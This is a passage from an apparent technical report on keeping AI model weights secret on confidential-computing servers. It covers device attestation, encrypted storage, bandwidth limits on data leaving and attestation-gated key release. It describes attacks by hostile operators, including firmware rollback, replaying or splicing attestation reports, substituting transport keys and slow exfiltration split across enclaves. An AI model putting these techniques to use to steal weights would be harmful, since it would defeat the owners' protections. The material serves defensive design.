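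The host's software enforces that last restriction, and a hostile operator could replace that software. A verifier should therefore not count a missing host feature as protection, and still needs evidence that the accelerator itself blocks the network card's requests.

Without GPUDirect RDMA, data going from a GPU to another server must pass through the VM. The GPU encrypts the data into a bounce buffer, the VM decrypts it and encrypts it again for the network, and the network card sends it. The receiving server reverses these steps. The whole route can run no faster than the encrypted connection between processor and GPU, which carries about 10 GB/s on a B200. NVIDIA quotes network bandwidth of 1.6 terabits per second, or 200 GB/s, for each Rubin GPU. Asad and Grunseid call transfers between servers structurally harder in confidential mode but did not measure them, so the size of the slowdown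 is unknown.

A future design could make RDMA safe by having the sending accelerator encrypt data with a key it shares only with the receiving accelerator. The network card would then carry ciphertext at full speed. The alternative is to admit the card and let it read plaintext from the accelerator.

| Method | What the card handles | Status in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption inside the VM | Ciphertext | Works with any card |
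| Encryption on an untrusted card | Plaintext | Unsafe, because the host can read the shared memory |
| Encryption on an admitted card | Plaintext | Needs TDISP support in the card, processor and software |
| GPUDirect RDMA | Plaintext, unless the accelerator encrypts first | Unsupported in NVIDIA's 2025 documents |

NVIDIA lists current support in an online compatibility matrix. An operator who needs RDMA in late 2026 should look for an explicit entry there, since newer hardware does not necessarily support it.

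### When a programmable card decrypts traffic

The programmable network card poses a different problem because it runs an operating system that the cloud operator controls. BlueField-4, the version for the Rubin generation, has 64 processor cores and 128 GB of memory. NVIDIA designed it to run network, storage and security services away from the host, and it can encrypt and decrypt at 800 gigabits per second.

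If the operator moves the encrypted connection to remote storage onto this card, the card fetches and decrypts the data before passing them to the VM. If the connection's encryption was the only protection for the weights, they are then in plaintext in the card's memory, where anyone with administrative access to the card can copy them. In that case, the card belongs in the same category as the accelerators, even though it is still a network card.

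If the owner encrypted the file before uploading it, the card removes only the outer layer of encryption and still holds ciphertext. The operator can therefore use the card's encryption for its own purposes without affecting the owner, as long as the file key never reaches the card.

*An RDMA-First Object Storage System* argues for moving storage software onto a BlueField-3 card, where a smaller set of programs could control access to memory and issue rkeys that expire quickly. This would help against an attacker who has broken into the host, but much less against the operator, who administers both the host and the card. NVIDIA describes ASTRA, a feature of BlueField-4, in similar terms, as a single trusted control point for those who build AI infrastructure. ASTRA keeps that control point out of tenants' reach, which suits the provider but does little for a tenant who distrusts the provider.

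AMD's white paper anticipates VMs that admit programmable cards so that customers can use the cards to compute on confidential data. This is safe only if the card isolates the customer's data from the operator's software on the card, as TDISP requires. A valid certificate shows who made the card, but the weights' owner would still need evidence about who can log in to it.

### What NVIDIA's network cards report

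NVIDIA's attestation for network devices uses SPDM version 1.1. Version 5.0 of its documentation lists the ConnectX-7, -8 and -9 network cards, the BlueField-3 and the NVLink 6 switch chip. NVIDIA publishes the reference values in a standard format called CoRIM, so a model owner can build its own verifier, but NVIDIA still decides which firmware is good, as it does for GPUs.

NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes five reference values for the ConnectX-7. One is a version number for the measurement format, and the other four are hashes of the firmware the card loads at successive stages of startup. A match shows that the card started with firmware NVIDIA released, but these values do not cover the card's settings.

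The BlueField-3 reports more. NVIDIA (2025) specifies eleven measurements and states which ones have published reference values:

| Measurement | Content | Reference value published |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version of the measurement format | Yes |
| 2 to 4 | Hashes of the firmware for the security controller, the network hardware and the Arm processor cores | Yes |
| 5 and 6 | Hashes of the rollback counters for the network hardware and the Arm cores | No |
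| 7 to 10 | Hashes of the security configuration of the network hardware, the Arm cores and two stages of the security controller's firmware | No |
| 11 | Manufacturer and model numbers | Yes |

A rollback counter sets the oldest firmware that a device will accept. Without a reference value, a verifier cannot tell from the hash whether the operator could reinstall a flawed version after the check. The configuration hashes have the same drawback, because they do not reveal individual settings.

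NVIDIA labels all six of these measurements "instance-based", meaning that they vary from card to card, so no published value could match every card. Similarly, NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements* gives reference values for TPMs, the chips that record how a computer started, but covers only values that stay the same across machines and configurations. This rule is practical, but it leaves out the settings that an operator is most likely to have changed. An owner could record the six values while the card is in a known good state and investigate any later change. This would catch tampering after that point, but the owner would have to record the values again after each legitimate change.

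The eleven measurements also include only one hash for "ARM Firmware" and no entry for the operating system or programs that run on the Arm cores. A card could match every published value while the operator runs a program on it that copies traffic. Before trusting a BlueField with plaintext, a verifier would need to know how much of the card's software the hash covers and have separate evidence about the rest.

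A BlueField-3 has two attestation targets, according to NVIDIA's documentation for the card's management software. One holds the measurements of the Arm cores and network hardware. The other holds those of a small management controller on the card, which has its own firmware, so a complete check covers both targets.

The evidence reaches the verifier through systems that the operator runs. Version 6.0 of NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists these devices as supporting SPDM over MCTP, a protocol that management controllers use to communicate with components. For the BlueField, an administrator requests the evidence over the network from the card's management controller. Like a GPU's management report, this evidence does not show which confidential VM, if any, uses the card.

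NVIDIA's documents are also inconsistent about whether BlueField-3 attestation is ready. Versions 5.0 and 6.0 list the card, but the December 2025 specification lists support as coming in a future release, and the page with the ConnectX-7 values says BlueField-3 information will follow. An owner should obtain the reference file for the card's firmware version before adding it to a policy.

### Encrypted volumes and drives

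A drive can store encrypted data without holding the key. The VM's software obtains the key from a key broker, opens the encrypted volume and decrypts each block after reading it. In NVIDIA's confidential container design, a program inside the VM called the Confidential Data Hub receives the secrets and manages the encrypted storage. The VM also downloads and unpacks its software images inside protected memory, so the host never handles them unencrypted.

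The host still decides which volumes to attach, and NVIDIA warns that a host that manipulates them can expose a program to malicious storage. For example, a program might be configured to write decrypted weights to a cache directory that is supposed to be on an encrypted volume. If the host attaches an ordinary disk instead, and the software does not check, the program writes the weights in plaintext to the operator's drive. The measured software should therefore open the encrypted volume itself and stop if that fails. The VM can encrypt temporary files with a key that it generates at startup and keeps only in private memory, so the files become unreadable once the VM shuts down.

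A self-encrypting drive holds the key itself, encrypts data as they arrive and decrypts them before sending them back. This protects the data if someone steals the drive, but the drive's firmware and the connection to the server both handle plaintext. On a confidential server, that plaintext would also pass through shared memory. A self-encrypting drive can therefore safely add a second layer beneath the owner's encryption, but it can't replace that encryption.

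SPDM lets a drive prove its model and firmware. If the drive holds only ciphertext, this evidence helps the operator detect counterfeit parts or faulty firmware but adds little to the secrecy of the weights. A drive that handles plaintext would need to provide this evidence and also support TDISP and link encryption, and the VM would have to accept the drive in the same way it accepts an accelerator.

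NVIDIA's GPUDirect Storage sends data from a drive or storage server straight into GPU memory. GPUDirect RDMA is on NVIDIA's lists of unsupported features and GPUDirect Storage is not, but both require another device to reach GPU memory by DMA, which confidential mode is supposed to block. Direct transfer would also bypass the VM, which could then no longer decrypt the file, so either the drive would have to send plaintext or the accelerator would need the file key. Giving the accelerator the key would let the drive handle only ciphertext, and it resembles the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic in which only the accelerator can decrypt the weights.

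### An old file that passes every check

Encryption keeps a drive from reading the weights, but it doesn't control which ciphertext the drive returns. Suppose the owner replaces version 7 of a model with version 8, which fixes a safety flaw. The owner encrypts both with the same key and signs both. An operator who prefers the old model keeps a copy of version 7 and has the drive return it. The VM decrypts the file, finds a valid signature and runs the flawed model.

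Common disk encryption is weaker still. Its usual mode, AES-XTS, does not add an authentication code to each block, so an altered block decrypts to garbage without an error. An old copy of a block decrypts correctly if the drive returns it in the same position, so the drive could mix parts of two versions.

Signed hashes prevent pieces of different model versions from being mixed. The owner divides the file into pieces, hashes each one, and signs a manifest that lists the hashes, the model's name, and its version number. For a 700 GB file in 1 GB pieces, the manifest has 700 hashes of 32 bytes each, or about 22 kilobytes in all. The VM verifies the signature, then checks each piece against the manifest as it arrives, before sending it to an accelerator. If the manifest is for version 8, a piece of version 7 fails this check because its hash does not match.

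But the operator can return all of version 7 with its own manifest, and everything will match. To detect this, the VM must get the current version number from a source the operator cannot roll back. The VM keeps no memory from before it started, and the drive can return an old copy of any record stored on it, even an encrypted one. The owner should therefore send the expected version number or manifest hash with the decryption key, over a connection tied to a fresh attestation report. The VM then rejects any other version.

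Alternatively, the owner can encrypt each version with a new key and stop releasing the old one. Version 7 then fails to decrypt on any VM that starts after the change. This is simpler for the VM's software, although the owner has to re-encrypt the whole file for each release and keep track of the keys. Neither method affects a VM already running version 7, so the owner has to restart it or tell it to reload.

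Rolling back the weights does not by itself reveal them, but rolling back the VM's list of approved devices or trusted certificates might. If the VM keeps such a list on an encrypted volume, an old copy could restore an entry the owner has since removed. These lists need the same version checks as the weights, unless the owner sends current copies each time the VM starts.

### The choice for the example server

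The 700-billion-weight model fits in the server's eight accelerators, so the server can run it without exchanging weights or intermediate results with other servers. The network cards carry the encrypted file, prompts and answers, and the owner can treat all seventeen devices as handling only ciphertext.

| Device | Choice | Evidence required | What a report from the device would add |
|---|---|---|---|
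| Eight network cards | Ciphertext only | The processor blocks them from private memory, the accelerators block outside access to their own memory, and the VM's measured software ends all encrypted connections itself | Assurance about reliability and firmware updates |
| Programmable card | Ciphertext only | The same, and the file key and connection keys never reach the card | Little, because the operator runs its software |
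| Eight drives | Ciphertext only | The VM's measured software opens the volumes, checks the signed manifest and the current version, and encrypts temporary files | Assurance about reliability and counterfeit parts |

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the processors, the accelerators and the VM's software, which the verifier has to check anyway. If a technician replaces a drive or a network card, the owner does not need to approve the new one.

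If a larger model spanned two servers, its accelerators would have to exchange data through the processors at roughly 10 GB/s each under this arrangement. An owner who found that too slow might want to admit the eight network cards. The verifier would then need signed firmware measurements and an interface report from each card, a record of its settings, proof of link encryption through every switch, and the same evidence from the server at the other end. The programmable card and the drives could stay as they are, since faster traffic between accelerators does not require either to read the weights.

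## Devices that cannot attest

An accelerator, or any card that the owner wants to admit to the trusted computing base, has to prove more about itself than a network card or drive that handles only ciphertext. Many devices in use today can't supply that proof. Some have none of the necessary hardware, while others lack only one part of it, and the remedy depends on which part is missing.

### Four missing features

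| Missing feature | What the verifier cannot establish | What a hostile operator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Protected identity key | That the device is the product it appears to be | Install a different card that returns the same identifiers |
| Signed measurements | That the device runs approved firmware | Load altered firmware onto a genuine card |
| Lockable configuration | That the settings are still the ones the VM checked | Change the settings after the check |
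| Encrypted link | That only the checked device can read or send the traffic | Record or alter traffic with a probe on the connection |

The identity key matters most because the other evidence depends on it. Without this key, a program on the host could produce measurements that look just like the device's, and a later software update cannot fix this. Someone could install a key after the device leaves the factory, but it would be only as trustworthy as the person who installed it and the storage that holds it.

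A device with a key but no signed measurements can prove that it is a real product, but not which firmware it is running. The manufacturer can sometimes add measurements with new firmware if the device already has permanent startup code that checks what it loads. Without that code, altered firmware could measure itself and report the approved values.

The risk from a missing lock depends on what the settings control. A fan speed setting is harmless, but one that opens a debugging port could expose the accelerator's memory. The verifier can request new measurements every hour, but an operator could still change a setting and restore it between requests.

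Software can make up for a missing encrypted link if the device can agree on session keys and decrypt what it receives, as NVIDIA's GPUs do with bounce buffers. A device that can do neither has to receive its data in plaintext.

By default, the processor keeps every device out of private memory, whether or not the device can attest, and none of these gaps weakens that rule. They matter when the VM is to share data that the device can read.

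### Devices that support SPDM but not TDISP

A device that supports SPDM but not TDISP can prove its identity and firmware but has no standard way to freeze its configuration. It also cannot supply an interface report, because a device produces one only when its interface is locked or running, as Poirier and colleagues explain. Since the report is optional in their token format, a remote verifier that doesn't receive one cannot tell whether the device lacks TDISP or the VM's software left the report out.

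Such a device can still hold weights if it protects itself in other ways. A Hopper GPU that uses bounce buffers encrypts its own traffic and blocks most outside access to its registers. A network card that offers only SPDM measurements usually lacks equivalent protection, so it should handle only ciphertext.

In *ACAI* (2023), Sridhara, Bertschi and colleagues at ETH Zurich tried to compensate on the processor's side for the missing lock. Their design for Arm processors gives a confidential VM, called a Realm, direct use of a PCI Express accelerator. The hypervisor must first hand the accelerator's registers and configuration space over to the Realm. Trusted firmware called the monitor then resets the accelerator, sets up link encryption and requests an attestation report, which becomes part of the Realm's own report.

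The hypervisor no longer controls the configuration space, so it cannot change the settings there. This replaces part of what TDISP does, but it doesn't cover settings that someone could change through another connection, such as a management port. The design assumes that the accelerator has disabled such ports.

Arm's original rules prevent an external device from reading a Realm's memory. ACAI lets an accelerator read part of it by keeping two versions of the table that records each page's owner. The processor cores use a version that assigns the memory shared with the accelerator to the Realms, so the hypervisor can't read it. The accelerator can read the same memory because the version for devices lists it as ordinary. The monitor also controls the IOMMU's tables, which block other devices from accessing this memory.

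Sridhara and colleagues compared this arrangement with one in which software encrypts all the data. The encrypted arrangement requires three copies of the data per transfer, while ACAI requires one. Relative to unprotected execution, the average overhead across the test programs was 0.7 times for ACAI and 49 times for software encryption.

These figures come from a simulator that counts instructions, because Arm processors with Realms were not yet in production. The researchers used an old consumer graphics card, the GeForce GTX 460 SE, and a reprogrammable chip, and they could not model the device's side of attestation. The 49-fold figure is also a poor estimate for current GPUs, which decrypt incoming data with dedicated copy engines and usually slow down far less.

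ACAI can sometimes compensate for a missing lock, but it cannot help a device that has no identity key, because it relies on the accelerator's own attestation. It also relies on the link encryption introduced with PCI Express 5. Intel, AMD and Arm have since pursued the same aim through TDISP, which makes the device itself responsible for the lock.

### The legacy entry in the Device Assignment Token

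The Device Assignment Token, the part of the VM's evidence that lists its devices, has a separate entry type for PCI Express hardware that cannot attest. Poirier and colleagues included it so that operators could keep using their existing equipment while they replace it.

The entry copies fields from the device's configuration space, a small block of registers that an operating system reads to identify connected devices. It must include a two-byte vendor code and a two-byte device code. The VM's software may add other fields, such as the revision number and the class of device, or include a 256-byte binary copy of the configuration space.

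Suppose that a server has two similar network cards, one of which supports SPDM.

| | Card without SPDM | Card with SPDM |
|---|---|---|
| Name in the token | Any text the VM's software chooses, such as the card's position on the bus | Taken from the card's certificate |
| Identity | Codes shared by every card of that model | A certificate for this card's own key |
| Firmware | No evidence | Measurements, which the card can sign |
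| Response to a nonce | None | A signature that includes the nonce |
| Signature over the entry | The VM's lead attester only | The lead attester, in addition to any signatures from the card |

The lead attester, the program in the VM that collects the evidence, signs the whole package. Its signature shows that this VM's software recorded those four bytes. If the verifier has checked the VM's measurements and trusts the software, it can conclude that the software actually read them. But the software read them through the host, which can return any values in response to a request for the configuration space. The signature therefore doesn't prove what the device is, or even that it exists.

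Even an honest host could not verify a device from its identification codes. Manufacturers' codes are public, and a card with programmable hardware can present another maker's codes. A genuine card with altered firmware would return the same four identifying bytes as an unaltered one.

The nonce shows only that the VM signed the package recently. The card never receives the nonce and has no key to sign a response with. A card with SPDM can sign the nonce with a key that the host doesn't have, so the host can't forge the response or change a measurement without invalidating the signature.

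Legacy entries are still useful because they list the devices the VM's software reports using. An unexpected code may indicate a mistake in the server's set-up. The owner's policy should allow such entries only for devices that handle ciphertext, and should block the key's release if an accelerator appears in one. These rules should be based on the entry's type rather than the name, because the software could give a legacy device the name of a trusted product.

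A good device may have no SPDM entry. For example, the current draft does not cover SPDM devices built into the processor chip, so the verifier would need to get their evidence in another format.

### Removing the device or denying it plaintext

The simplest remedy is to remove the device. The example server could do without its eight local drives if it fetched the encrypted weight file over the network each time it started. This would also close any path the processor doesn't control, such as one from a drive through a PCI Express switch to an accelerator's memory.

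Some devices can't be removed, because the operator needs the management controller and the server needs at least one network connection. Removal is also hard to prove remotely, because a verifier can't tell a missing device from one the host has left off the list of devices. An owner who relies on removal therefore needs someone to look inside the machine.

If a device that cannot attest stays connected, the VM can limit it to encrypted data. This is usually the best choice for drives and network cards, but it doesn't work for an accelerator, which needs unencrypted data to compute.

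Some researchers have tried to work around this by splitting the model, running the sensitive parts in a protected region of the processor and the heavy arithmetic on an untrusted accelerator. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024) write in *ASCEND-CC* that these split designs still have significant overhead and are vulnerable to attacks that recover private data. They are particularly unsuited to protecting weights, because the heavy arithmetic uses most of them.

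The owner of an accelerator that cannot attest has to replace it, enclose it in something that can attest, or find another reason to trust it.

### An attesting controller in front of the accelerator

*Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2019) proposes HETEE, a system that encloses ordinary, unmodified GPUs in a tamper-resistant box. The box also contains PCI Express switches and a small computer called the security controller, which has an identity key and can attest.

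HETEE would process a confidential task as follows:

1. The owner sends the controller a nonce. The controller returns a signed report on its own firmware and software, and they agree on an encryption key.
2. The owner encrypts the program and the data. The host passes them to the controller through a queue in memory but cannot read them.
3. The controller sets the switches so that the host can no longer see the chosen GPUs, and clears what earlier users left in them.
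4. The controller decrypts the task and runs it on the GPUs, using its own copy of NVIDIA's software.
5. The controller encrypts the results and sends them back through the host.

The attestation report covers only the controller, so the design depends on clearing the GPUs thoroughly, which proved difficult. On a TITAN X card, NVIDIA's reset command took about one second and cleared the main memory, but the researchers could not determine what it did to the caches and registers. Their own program overwrote 12 GB of main memory in 44 milliseconds. Turning off the power was the only method they listed as clearing everything, and it took minutes.

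Zhu and colleagues assume that the GPU's firmware carries out a reset command and clears the memory properly. If an operator had loaded malicious firmware onto the card before it went into the box, the controller's report would still be valid. Even a power cut does not remove altered firmware from a card's permanent storage.

The box would limit the damage because, while the GPU works on a confidential task, its PCI Express traffic has to pass through switches that the controller manages. The malicious firmware could not send weights straight to the host during that task. The greater danger is that the firmware could secretly store some of the weights and send them to the host later, when HETEE returns the idle GPU for ordinary work. An owner of valuable weights should give up the flexibility of sharing GPUs with the host and keep them in the box permanently.

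Zhu and colleagues built a partial prototype with four NVIDIA Tesla M40 GPUs. On a single GPU, throughput fell by an average of 12.34 percent for inference and 9.87 percent for training. The time to complete one request rose by 121.4 percent, partly because the prototype had to move data back and forth between the controller and the host. The researchers estimated that the extra hardware for eight GPUs would cost $2,779, about 4 percent of the price they gave for eight V100 GPUs.

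The prototype tested speed rather than security. Its controller could not run NVIDIA's software, so the researchers ran that software on the host, which would have access to the decrypted data. Their largest model had 138 million weights, about 1/5,000 as many as the model on the example server.

The example server would also need a different box. Its accelerators exchange data over fast links that bypass PCI Express, so the box would have to enclose those links and their switches as well. The controller would need enough processing power to feed eight modern accelerators. The owner would then be paying for a custom server, so accelerators with their own attestation would probably be the better purchase.

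### Checking the software on the accelerator

Dhar and colleagues took the opposite approach and made the accelerator protect itself from the host. They worked with Huawei's Ascend 910A, which already had a secret key in its fuses and startup code that checks the firmware's signature. They added confidential computing by changing the firmware and supporting software, without new hardware or a confidential VM.

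In Ascend-CC, the model's owner and the user each agree on a key with the accelerator. The host copies the encrypted weights, programs and user data into the accelerator's memory, along with a list of tasks. When the host commands the accelerator to run the model, the accelerator's firmware removes the host's access to that memory, checks the tasks, and only then decrypts the weights.

The accelerator has to check its tasks because the host writes the list, and a hostile host could add a step that copies some of the weights into the model's output. The model's owner therefore creates an authentication code over the programs in their correct order, and the accelerator won't start if the tasks don't match it. After the run, the firmware encrypts the output before the host can read it.

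This added little to the running time of large models. For prompts of about 2,000 tokens, the overhead was 0.028 percent on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and 0.91 percent on GPT-Neo, which has 125 million. On GPT-Neo, it rose to 16.03 percent for prompts of 50 tokens, because encryption takes a fixed amount of time, which is a larger share of a short calculation. Loading GPT-Neo took 50 to 71 percent longer, but the unprotected load took only about a quarter of a second.

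The tests ran one request at a time on an accelerator with 32 GB of memory, using models of up to 13 billion weights. A 700-billion-weight model would need many such accelerators and protected links between them.

Ascend-CC can't help a device that has no identity key, but it shows that an accelerator without confidential computing may lack only the right firmware. An owner should ask the manufacturer whether the device is missing the key or just the firmware, because if it accepts only firmware the manufacturer has signed, nobody else can make the change.

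| Design | Hardware required | What attests | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HETEE (2019) | Tamper-resistant box, security controller and PCI Express switches | The controller, but not the GPUs | 12.34% less throughput when running models |
| ACAI (2023) | Arm processor with Realms, and an accelerator with attestation and link encryption | The processor and the accelerator | Overhead of 0.7 times unprotected execution, in simulation |
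| Ascend-CC (2024) | Accelerator with a fused key and verified startup | The accelerator | 0.028% to 0.91% more time for 2,000-token prompts |

In their March 2026 draft, Thiergart and colleagues call Ascend-CC one of two promising ways to prevent an attacker from combining permitted operations to leak data. The other is to bundle a model's operations into a few large programs and check that none can leak data, alone or together. A lab could do this without help from the chip's manufacturer, though Thiergart and colleagues warn that it may make the software harder to build. Honeycomb, a 2023 design that Dhar and colleagues include in their survey of earlier work, also validates GPU programs before they run.

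Checking these programs does not show that the accelerator will run them faithfully. The firmware that receives a program could ignore it, or run it correctly while copying the weights elsewhere, so the lab needs a separate reason to trust the firmware.

Software attestation tries to provide grounds for trusting a device's firmware without relying on a secret key. The verifier sends the device a random challenge and asks for a checksum of its memory, calculated in an order that depends on the challenge. To produce the correct checksum, altered firmware has to substitute the original contents during the calculation, which takes longer. The verifier accepts the answer only if it is correct and arrives on time.

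Suppose an unmodified accelerator needs 100 milliseconds to answer a challenge and an altered one needs 105. A limit of 102 milliseconds would separate them, but an operator could still pass by running the altered version on a chip that was 5 percent faster. The operator could also forward the challenge to a clean accelerator, if the delay was short enough. The verifier therefore has to know exactly which hardware is answering, which an identity key would have shown.

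An accelerator also has several small processors with their own memory, and the main computing cores may not be able to read all of it. A checksum would miss anything hidden in the memory those cores can't read. Dhar and colleagues note that most examples of software attestation involve small internet-connected devices, which are much simpler than a modern accelerator. For protecting valuable weights, a timing test can at most supplement physical control of the hardware.

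### Inspection and custody

An owner with physical access to a device can check things that the device cannot prove. Inspectors can compare a card with the manufacturer's reference photographs, X-ray it for added components, check its serial number against purchase records and look for unlisted cards in the server. With the right equipment, they can also read the firmware directly from its storage chip, rather than rely on a report from a possibly compromised device, and compare it with the manufacturer's copy.

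The SL5 draft adopts some of these methods, including physical inspection, tests for counterfeit parts and checks on where components came from. It also tells labs to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The tests should confirm that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs and that the accelerator rejects unsigned firmware.

Inspecting a sample of accelerators works well for finding design flaws, because every unit of the same model should have them. It is much less effective against an attacker who tampers with a few units. If 5 accelerators in a delivery of 1,000 are bad and the lab inspects 50 at random, it has about a 77 percent chance of missing all 5. Attestation gives the lab a further check on every unit, so a lab whose accelerators cannot attest should inspect each one.

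An inspection also establishes the device's condition only on the day it takes place. Someone could replace the card the next morning, or an administrator could install new firmware over the network. The owner therefore needs to keep custody of the device after the inspection, using seals, cameras, records of every visit and a way to block firmware updates, such as a physical write-protect switch.

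Under the physical access rules set by Thiergart and colleagues, only staff with the highest of five clearance levels may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Every entrance has two interlocking doors to stop anyone from following an authorised person inside. These measures make tampering harder, but they are a laborious substitute for a signature from a chip.

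Custody suits a lab that runs its own data centre. A cloud customer can rarely inspect a rented server, so it has to rely on the provider or an independent auditor. A regulator could send inspectors, but would also need to control the seals and cameras, since the lab itself may have a reason to swap the hardware.

Even a very good inspection is unlikely to find a malicious circuit inside a chip. An identity key would not reveal one either, because the manufacturer would certify the altered chip as genuine.

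### Limiting how fast weights can leave

If a device cannot prove that it is trustworthy, the owner can limit what an attacker could steal through it. The SL5 draft requires a physical limit on how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave, so that an attacker who has defeated the other protections still can't copy the weights out quickly. Larger transfers must use encrypted physical media.

Suppose, for example, that a model occupies 1 TB, or 8 trillion bits, and the limit is 1 megabit per second. Sending the whole model would take 8 million seconds, which is about 93 days. A single network card running at 400 gigabits per second could send it in 20 seconds.

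The 93 days assume that the thief uses the whole connection without interruption, sends the weights at full size and has no other way out. Changing these assumptions makes a large difference:

| Situation | Time to remove 1 TB |
|---|---|
| The thief has the whole connection | 93 days |
| Legitimate traffic takes up half of it | 185 days |
| The thief compresses the weights to half their size | 46 days |
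| Ten enclaves hold the same model, and the thief takes a different tenth from each | 9 days |
| No limit, one 400-gigabit card | 20 seconds |

A limit on each enclave's output protects the weights less as the number of enclaves grows, so a lab with many enclaves should also limit their combined output.

The limit slows theft but does not prevent it. After 30 days, the thief in the first case would have 324 GB, nearly a third of the model. The lab needs to discover the leak before the thief copies the rest, for example by looking for unexplained traffic. Detection is difficult if the attacker hides the weights inside ordinary answers, but those answers also count towards the limit.

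A connection of one megabit per second can carry 125,000 characters of text per second, ignoring the overhead of network protocols. If each user receives 200 characters per second, it could serve about 600 users at once. It would be far too slow for images, video, or training a model across several sites. Copying the example server's 700 GB weight file once would take 65 days.

Each Weight Enclave has to be in a single facility, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this limit may make training across several facilities infeasible. They speculate that the sites could train separately and exchange their updates once a day on physical media. They list the security of long-distance connections as an open question and invite evidence that might change the requirement.

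The limit has to cover every route by which data can leave. The management controller on the example server has its own network port, so data could bypass a limit on only the nine network cards. Someone could also carry the weights out on physical media, since one drive can hold the whole model. The draft therefore requires labs to have two people approve sensitive operations on weights, including at least one custodian with the highest clearance. It also requires shielded racks, because a compromised system might send data through its radio emissions.

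An attacker who collects enough of a model's answers can also train a similar model on them without taking the weights. A limit that lets ordinary answers through will let these through as well.

The main advantage for a verifier is that the limit does not depend on the behavior of any device inside the enclave. An inspector can examine the few connections that cross the boundary and confirm that the equipment there cannot run faster than the limit or accept new settings from inside the enclave. A remote customer would still have to trust the inspector.

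A lab that already owns accelerators without attestation could therefore use them in an enclave with a strict limit, if it inspects each one and keeps it in custody. This would be a reasonable temporary arrangement if the lab controls the building and can replace the hardware later. It would not justify sending weights to someone else's server, where the weights' owner controls neither the accelerators nor the outbound connections.

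## Releasing the weight key only to approved devices

The example server cannot decrypt the weight file until a key broker sends it the key. The broker runs outside the server, on the owner's premises or at a company the owner trusts, so the server's operator cannot override its decisions. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a broker that runs in its own confidential VM, so an owner could check the broker's software before giving it a key.

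### From challenge to key

A careful release has seven steps:

1. The VM asks for the key to a particular weight file. The broker replies with a challenge, a nonce that it will accept only once and only for a short time.
2. The VM's software creates a fresh pair of transport keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key, which stays in the VM's private memory, can decrypt it.
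3. The software passes the nonce to the eight accelerators and collects their signed reports. It hashes the nonce, the reports and the public transport key together, and the processor includes that hash in the VM's own signed report.
4. A verifier checks the signatures, certificates, revocation status and measurements.
5. The broker compares the verifier's results with the owner's policy and refuses if any rule fails.
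6. If every rule passes, the broker encrypts the weight key with the public transport key and sends it to the VM, with the hash of the current version's manifest.
7. The VM decrypts the weight key, deletes the transport keys and starts loading the model. The broker logs the request and its decision.

Because the verifier can be separate from the broker, the result format by Kostal and colleagues has a field for the transport key, which the verifier copies from the evidence for the broker to use. Their sample result is valid for eight hours. A broker that accepted any unexpired result might release the key to a server that had changed since it was verified, so the broker should also require the result to include the nonce from the current request.

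A verifier has to read data from machines that may be hostile. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing verifiers use a separate plug-in for each type of hardware, and that a bug in one plug-in can compromise the checks for all of them. It proposes running each plug-in in a sandbox that limits what the plug-in can access. With either design, the owner should keep the weight keys on a different machine from the verifier.

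### What goes wrong without each binding

The key can go to the wrong device even when every signature in the request is valid, because an attacker can combine genuine signed data from different machines or times.

| Missing link | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Nonce to reports | Replay reports from before a change of firmware |
| Accelerator reports to VM | Submit reports from good accelerators in another rack |
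| Transport key to VM report | Substitute another public key and receive the weight key |
| Running program to VM report | Request the key from a different program on the same machine |
| Policy to weight file | Submit a more lenient policy with the request |

The transport key, the public key the broker uses to encrypt the weight key, is the easiest to overlook. Suppose an operator's laptop forwards the broker's challenge to a clean server, which returns genuine, fresh reports. The laptop then sends those reports to the broker with its own public key. If nothing ties the public key to the reports, the broker encrypts the weight key for the laptop. Including a hash of the proper public key in the VM's report prevents this, because the laptop's key won't match the hash.

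Some systems, including the VMs in Secret Network Foundation's *Verification by Default* (2026), tie the evidence to a TLS connection instead. This may not be secure. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of binding evidence to a connection, and none prevented attacks in which a client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a malicious one.

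If the weight key is encrypted to a transport key in the signed evidence, its protection does not depend on the security of the connection, provided the matching private key never leaves the VM. An owner should still ask the broker's developer for a formal analysis of the whole exchange.

Confidential AI's product runs many containers (programs packaged with the files they need) inside one confidential VM. The VM's launch measurements cover the software that starts containers but not the containers themselves, so two containers in the same VM present the same attestation. If the broker checked only those measurements, any container could fetch a secret meant for another. The company therefore adds the program's identity to the signed evidence. A container with a different image, or the same image with different start-up options, can obtain the encrypted weights but not the key.

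### A policy for the example server

The policy below assumes the example server has eight B200 accelerators, which together have enough memory for the 700 GB model. The time limits are illustrative.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Default | Refuse. Release the key only if every rule passes, and treat missing or unreadable evidence as a failure |
| Freshness | All the reports answer this request's nonce and arrive within two minutes |
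| Binding | The VM's signed report covers the accelerator reports and the transport key |
| Confidential VM | The software has the approved measurement, debug mode is off, and the processor's firmware is on the accepted list |
| Accelerators | Exactly eight B200s in confidential mode, with eight different identities and no revoked certificates |
| Accelerator firmware | The VBIOS and driver versions are on the accepted list, and the measurements match their reference values |
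| Accelerator switches | Each switch passes attestation, unless the owner has evidence that switches never hold the link keys |
| Interface state | With bounce buffers, no device can read private memory. With TDISP, only the eight accelerators can, and their interfaces are locked or running |
| Devices that cannot attest | Network cards and drives may handle ciphertext. Refuse if an accelerator has only a legacy entry |
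| Unlisted devices | Refuse if the VM has given one access to private memory. Otherwise, log it and notify the owner |
| Duration | The approval lasts one hour, after which the VM must renew it or stop |

The rule on debug mode is needed because Intel's debug mode lets the hypervisor read a VM's private memory. Kostal and colleagues' format reports the debug setting separately from the software's measurement, so a policy that checked only the measurement could release the weights to a VM in debug mode.

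The firmware rule also has to cover measurements without a reference value. In Kostal and colleagues' sample, the GPU returns two groups of measurements, for its fuses and some of its firmware, that the verifier cannot find in NVIDIA's reference files, but the GPU still receives the status "affirming". The owner should withhold the key in such a case unless the policy names the measurement as an exception.

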